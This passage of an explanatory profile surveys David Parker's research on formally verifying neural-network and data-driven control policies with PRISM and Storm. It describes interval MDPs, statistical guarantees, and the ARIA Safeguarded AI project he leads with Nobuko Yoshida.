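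An alternative method treats the network as a black box. It explores a known MDP state by state, as PRISM does, and queries the network for its action probabilities in each state. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, the resulting Markov chain has a transition to that state with probability 0.06. Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM, then analyses the chain. The size of the network affects only how long each query takes, and the properties being checked do not need a time limit.

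Gross and Spieker applied this to a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons that plays a simplified version of the climbing game Crazy Climber. The chain had 40,960 states and took about 22 minutes to build and check. The probability that the climber collided with a falling object was 1. A quicker method that follows only the network's most likely action in each state gave a probability of 0, so ignoring a policy's randomness can hide a failure completely.

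This approach requires finitely many states and actions, a known MDP, and a policy without memory. Its main limit is the number of states and transitions. It could not give a guarantee for every starting angle of a pendulum, since there are infinitely many. A user could round the angles to a grid, but the result would hold only for the rounded system. Queries therefore suit large networks in small discrete environments, while abstraction suits small networks in continuous ones.

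### Networks that perceive, strategies that are computed

Parker also worked on systems in which the neural network handles only perception. The network turns what the agent senses into one of a few labels, called percepts, and a conventional program chooses the actions. The task is to synthesise a good strategy for an agent that perceives its environment through a network.

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), by a team including Yan, Santos, Norman, Parker and Kwiatkowska, introduced a game model for agents that perceive their environment through neural networks. In its example, two cars look for parking spaces in a square area. Their positions are continuous, but a network maps each position to one of 16 grid cells, and all positions mapped to the same cell give the same percept.

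Value iteration can then work on regions instead of single states. In each round, the algorithm cuts the regions into pieces. All points in a piece have the same percepts and rewards, and any given pair of actions moves them all into the same region from the previous round. They therefore have the same value, so the algorithm needs to solve only one small game per piece. The method maximises a discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less, so its values are not probabilities of failure like those PRISM computes.

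*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) extended the model to players whose goals are not directly opposed. Both papers let a strategy depend on the full state. For example, a car could act on its exact position even when its network had put it in the wrong cell. These games could therefore understate the harm from poor perception.

The team first addressed this for a single agent, in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), and then for games, in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023). In the games paper, one player knows only its own situation and the percepts from its network, while its opponent sees everything. This assumption is cautious and also makes the problem easier, because if neither player could see the full state, each would need beliefs about the other's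 beliefs, and so on without end. As in the earlier work on POMDPs, the algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the value.

The main case study is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Yan and colleagues trained a network on real video data to take two successive positions of a pedestrian and classify the person as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The car chooses how hard to brake or accelerate based on its own speed and this label. The analysis treats the pedestrian as a fully informed opponent, so it covers the worst case. In many cases the algorithm found a safe strategy. In one example the network detected the pedestrian's intention much later, and the team could not find a strategy that was always safe.

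Yan and colleagues also compared two networks in a game where a pursuer uses a network to work out which of nine grid cells it is in. With the less accurate network, the pursuer repeatedly mistook its location and moved the wrong way, and the evader took advantage. Analysing the network together with the decisions that depend on it can show which perception errors matter, while an accuracy score treats all errors alike. But the calculations with polyhedra require a lot of computation, and Yan and colleagues present the method mainly as a baseline for faster ones.

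### Size limits by 2026

Later progress has come mostly on the narrower question of whether a network picks an unsafe action anywhere in a given region of inputs. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe tools for such single decisions as the most mature in the field. Some can now map most of the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. On one collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all of these inputs, while a faster method with no false alarms found 91% of them in 13 seconds.

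Faster checks of single decisions could speed up methods like Bacci and Parker's, which also have to bound a network's output over a region, but the number of regions would still grow with every time step. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck for guarantees over many steps, and they found no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods. Their tests of single-decision tools used small control problems, including the cartpole.

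They also list kinds of policy that existing methods handle badly. A policy with memory can act differently in the same situation depending on what came before, so a verifier has to work out which memories are possible. With several agents, the number of joint states grows exponentially. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use operations that aren't piecewise linear, as many of these tools require. Most methods, including all three that Bacci developed with Parker, assume that an accurate model of the environment is available.

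## Guarantees from data and the ARIA project, 2022 to 2026

A drone's designer may know exactly how the drone responds to its motors but not how the wind will push it. From 2022, Parker and colleagues published methods that use data in place of the unknown parts of a model. The first method estimated only the random disturbances, and the latest needs no model. The guarantees from these methods hold only with a stated confidence level, because the data could always be unrepresentative.

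### Control under unknown noise

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) presents a control method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of random disturbances, or noise. Engineers often assume that this distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve) because this simplifies the mathematics, but turbulence, for example, fits that curve poorly. The method needs only samples of the noise, from experiments or a simulator, and the system's equations of motion, which must be linear. According to Parker, the paper was one of six to win a distinguished paper award at the AAAI 2022 conference.

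The method divides the possible positions and velocities into regions, which become the states of an interval MDP. Each action aims for a target point, usually the centre of a region. An action is available in a region only if, without noise, the motors could take the drone from anywhere in that region exactly to the target. With noise, the drone ends up at the target plus a random error, wherever in the region it started, so the transition probabilities are the same for every point in the region. This avoids a problem with the abstractions of neural policies, whose bounds tended to loosen with each step.

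To estimate these probabilities, the method adds each noise sample to the target point and counts how many results fall in each region. It then computes an interval for each probability rather than a single estimate. If 70 out of 100 results fall in a region, the interval at 99% confidence runs from about 0.50 to 0.86. If 2,240 out of 3,200 fall there, the same proportion, the interval narrows to about 0.66 to 0.74. PRISM then finds the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of success, and a controller turns the policy's actions into motor commands during the flight.

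In one experiment, a simulated drone had to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting obstacles. The model had 25,515 regions, and the required probability of success was 0.75. Badings and colleagues started with 25 noise samples and repeatedly doubled the number. In strong turbulence, the guaranteed probability of success reached 0.75 at 3,200 samples. They also built an ordinary MDP that treated the observed proportions as exact probabilities, and tested the controllers from both models in 10,000 simulated flights. The ordinary MDP predicted a much higher success rate than its controller achieved, whereas the guarantee from the interval MDP held.

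The 99% confidence applied to each interval separately, so in a large model some intervals would probably be wrong. In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) extended the confidence level to the whole model and the guarantees to tasks with no time limit. Their new example was a satellite that had to dock with another while avoiding a third. To be 95% confident in the whole model, they had to limit the chance of error in each interval to about 8 in a billion. The guaranteed probability of success was 56%, and the controller succeeded in 74% of simulations.

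The satellite's position and velocity together have six dimensions, and the model already had 158,125 regions, so halving each region's width in every dimension would multiply that number by 64. The method also assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere and at all times, which would not be true of a drone that meets stronger gusts between buildings. The 2021 paper gives a region zero probability if no sample falls in it, so the model leaves out any rare gust that the samples missed.

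### Learning the transition probabilities

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Suilen, Parker and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their algorithm starts by giving each possible transition a probability interval from almost 0 to almost 1. It then repeatedly runs the system, updates the intervals and computes a new robust policy. Users can stop at any time and take the latest policy, together with its worst-case performance under the current intervals. During learning, the algorithm follows the policy that would be best if every probability had the most favourable value in its interval, so it tries promising actions it has little data on.

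There are two ways to update the intervals. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical formula, and gives intervals with a known confidence level. The other treats the current interval as if it were based on a certain number of earlier samples, called its weight here, and reduces that weight when new data contradict the interval. Suppose an action's success probability has an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 with a weight of 10 samples, and the action then succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. With the full weight, the new interval is 0.73 to 0.80. If the contradiction halves the weight to 5, the new interval is 0.80 to 0.84.

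With a cap on the weight, this second method can also adapt to a changing environment. In one test, Suilen and colleagues changed the transition probabilities partway through learning. Of the three methods they compared, only this one found the best policy both before and after the change. But its intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probability. In the example above, the success rate in the new data was 0.9, which lies outside the updated interval. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a guarantee, but only if the probabilities never change.

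*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) addresses environments that vary from one deployment to the next. For example, a drone may face different wind each day, and each day's weather gives a different MDP. The designer knows neither these MDPs nor how often each kind of weather occurs, but can fly the drone on a sample of days. The method trains a policy on some of those days and tests it on the others. For each test day, it learns an interval MDP and computes the policy's worst-case performance. The lowest result becomes the guarantee, and a statistical theorem limits the risk that performance on a new day will fall below it.

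In a simulated version of this problem, the guarantee was a 0.71 probability of reaching the goal without a crash. With 99% confidence, the policy's probability of success would fall below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of new environments. When Schnitzer and colleagues tried the policy in 1,000 new environments, it fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. Users who can accept more risk can get a higher guarantee by ignoring the worst test results. Leaving out the ten worst of the 300 test environments raised the limit on the risk to 7.5%.

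This method needs a lot of data and a known, finite set of states. The experiments used up to a million runs in each environment. The allowance for error must also cover every unknown transition, so intervals get wider as models grow. Pooling data from transitions known to share a probability, such as two stretches of corridor with the same wet floor, can narrow the intervals. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025), by the same three researchers, reduces the data needed for models whose states consist of several variables.

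### Guarantees without a model

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a single policy trained to perform many tasks, without learning a model. A task can be a new environment, a new goal or both. The tester draws some tasks at random, runs the finished policy several times on each, and chooses a required level of performance, such as a 90% success rate. The method then gives an upper bound, ε, on the probability that the policy will fall below this level on a new task.

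Suppose first that the tester knows the policy's exact performance on each sampled task, and that all 250 sampled tasks meet the requirement. If the policy fell short on a fraction ε of all tasks, the probability that 250 random tasks would all pass is (1 − ε)^250. For 99% confidence, the theorem sets

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{250} = \frac{0.01}{251},$$

which gives ε ≈ 0.04. The tester can therefore be 99% confident that the policy falls short on at most 4% of tasks. If 10 of the 250 had failed, the bound would be about 11%.

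The calculation divides by 251 because the full method has a setting with up to 251 possible values, and the tester may choose among them after seeing the data. Dividing keeps the guarantee valid even if the tester picks the most favourable value. This ideal case doesn't need the setting, and without the division the bound would be 1.8%.

In practice, the tester has to estimate performance from a limited number of runs, which weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, the method replaces each observed success rate with a lower bound. If the policy succeeds in 950 out of 1,000 runs, the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is about 0.92. The task would pass a requirement of 0.90 but fail one of 0.93, despite the observed rate of 0.95.

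Second, some of these lower bounds may be wrong. Each has at most a 0.01% chance of error, but across 250 tasks the chance of at least one error could be about 2.5%, which is more than the 1% allowed for the whole guarantee. The guarantee therefore cannot depend on every bound being right. The adjustable setting is the number of bounds that must be right. Here the best choice is 248, with the other two tasks counted as possible failures. If all 250 lower bounds meet the requirement, ε is then about 0.059 instead of 0.04.

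The calculation takes a fraction of a second, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the network, so it can be used for policies far too large for the methods Bacci and Parker developed. But it doesn't show why a policy fails or on which tasks, whereas an abstraction can at least show which starting states have high bounds.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments:

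- In a grid world, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges, and the slipperiness varies between tasks.
- In Cheetah and Walker, a policy controls a running or walking robot whose mass and size vary.
- In Zones, a robot has to visit some coloured areas in a given order and avoid others. The tasks are formulas in linear temporal logic.

Each guarantee was based on 50 to 200 tasks, with 100 to 1,000 runs per task. The guarantees were checked against the true performance in each environment, estimated from 10 million runs. They were correct in all four environments and were closest to the true values where the policy was most reliable.

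They also compared the method with their earlier one, which learns interval MDPs, on two sizes of the grid world. With the same data, the new guarantees were consistently tighter. On the larger grid, the old guarantees became much weaker because the model had more transitions to estimate, but the new ones barely changed.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If a tester samples 250 summer days, the guarantee doesn't cover winter. The same problem arises when a tester samples tasks in a simulator and then deploys the policy on a real robot. Schnitzer and colleagues leave this problem to future work, along with ways to allow for a measured difference between the two distributions.

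Establishing a very low risk also takes many tasks. Even if the tester knew the exact performance on each one, the policy would have to pass about 14,000 tasks to bring ε down to 0.1%. The guarantee covers average performance on a task, so a policy that meets a 90% requirement can still fail on its first attempt.

For tasks with no time limit, the method also requires that performance in the part of a run the tester has seen be a lower bound on performance in the whole run. "Eventually reaches the goal" satisfies this condition because later events cannot undo a success, but "never crashes" does not, since a robot that has been safe for an hour may still crash later. The method can therefore certify that a policy will avoid crashing for a fixed time, but not that it will never crash. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker could prove such permanent safety for small networks with a known model.

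### The ARIA project

In April 2025, Parker and Nobuko Yoshida, another Oxford computer science professor, received funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. Their project, "Towards Large-Scale Validation of Business Process Artificial Intelligence", is part of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It was one of nine projects in the part of the programme on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

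A business process is a series of steps, such as those an insurer follows to handle a claim. Companies increasingly use AI to analyse or automate these processes. Yoshida and Parker's team plans to represent them as probabilistic models, analyse them with PRISM, compare the AI systems against safety benchmarks, and work with companies to apply the methods in practice. An insurer could use such a model to calculate the probability that an automated system pays a claim without a required check. Business processes suit PRISM better than a robot's continuous movements because they consist of distinct steps, but the models would still need a source for their probabilities, such as company records.

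In mid-2026, Parker's publication list included no paper with Yoshida since the project began, and none on business processes. Other members of the team may have published results without him. Two other ARIA projects partly funded the 2024 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues, while their 2026 paper instead credits the UKRI Erlangen AI Hub.

ARIA has since changed the programme's direction. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it will not go ahead with a planned second-phase funding call for applications in physical systems and industry. First-phase projects, including Yoshida and Parker's, will run to their scheduled end, and a few may receive extensions. ARIA says that frontier AI has advanced faster than it expected, and that it can now have more impact by developing general verification tools and applying them to cybersecurity. It has committed £22 million to eight new projects in that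 area.

### Public statements on AI safety

Parker's most direct public comment on AI safety is a joint statement with Yoshida in the University of Oxford's announcement. They say ARIA is "creating space to explore rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety", and that they want to provide quantitative guarantees to support the safe deployment of AI in business processes.

Parker's home page, which has news up to April 2024, lists two main interests: verification that accounts for uncertainty about the model, especially in systems that learn, and verification of systems with several agents. Parker wants to apply both to "AI-driven systems such as robotics and autonomous systems". Parker's teaching and talks in 2023 covered the same subjects. They included a summer school course on model uncertainty, taught with Nick Hawes and Bruno Lacerda, and a keynote on multi-agent verification.

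Two of the joint papers include brief comments on their social impact. Suilen and colleagues saw no immediate negative effects but could not rule out misuse, because MDPs have so many applications. Schnitzer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that their work had many potential consequences for society, but they did not feel any needed to be highlighted.

Neither the ARIA announcement nor Parker's home page discusses catastrophic risks from AI or how governments should regulate it, so neither shows what he thinks about these subjects.
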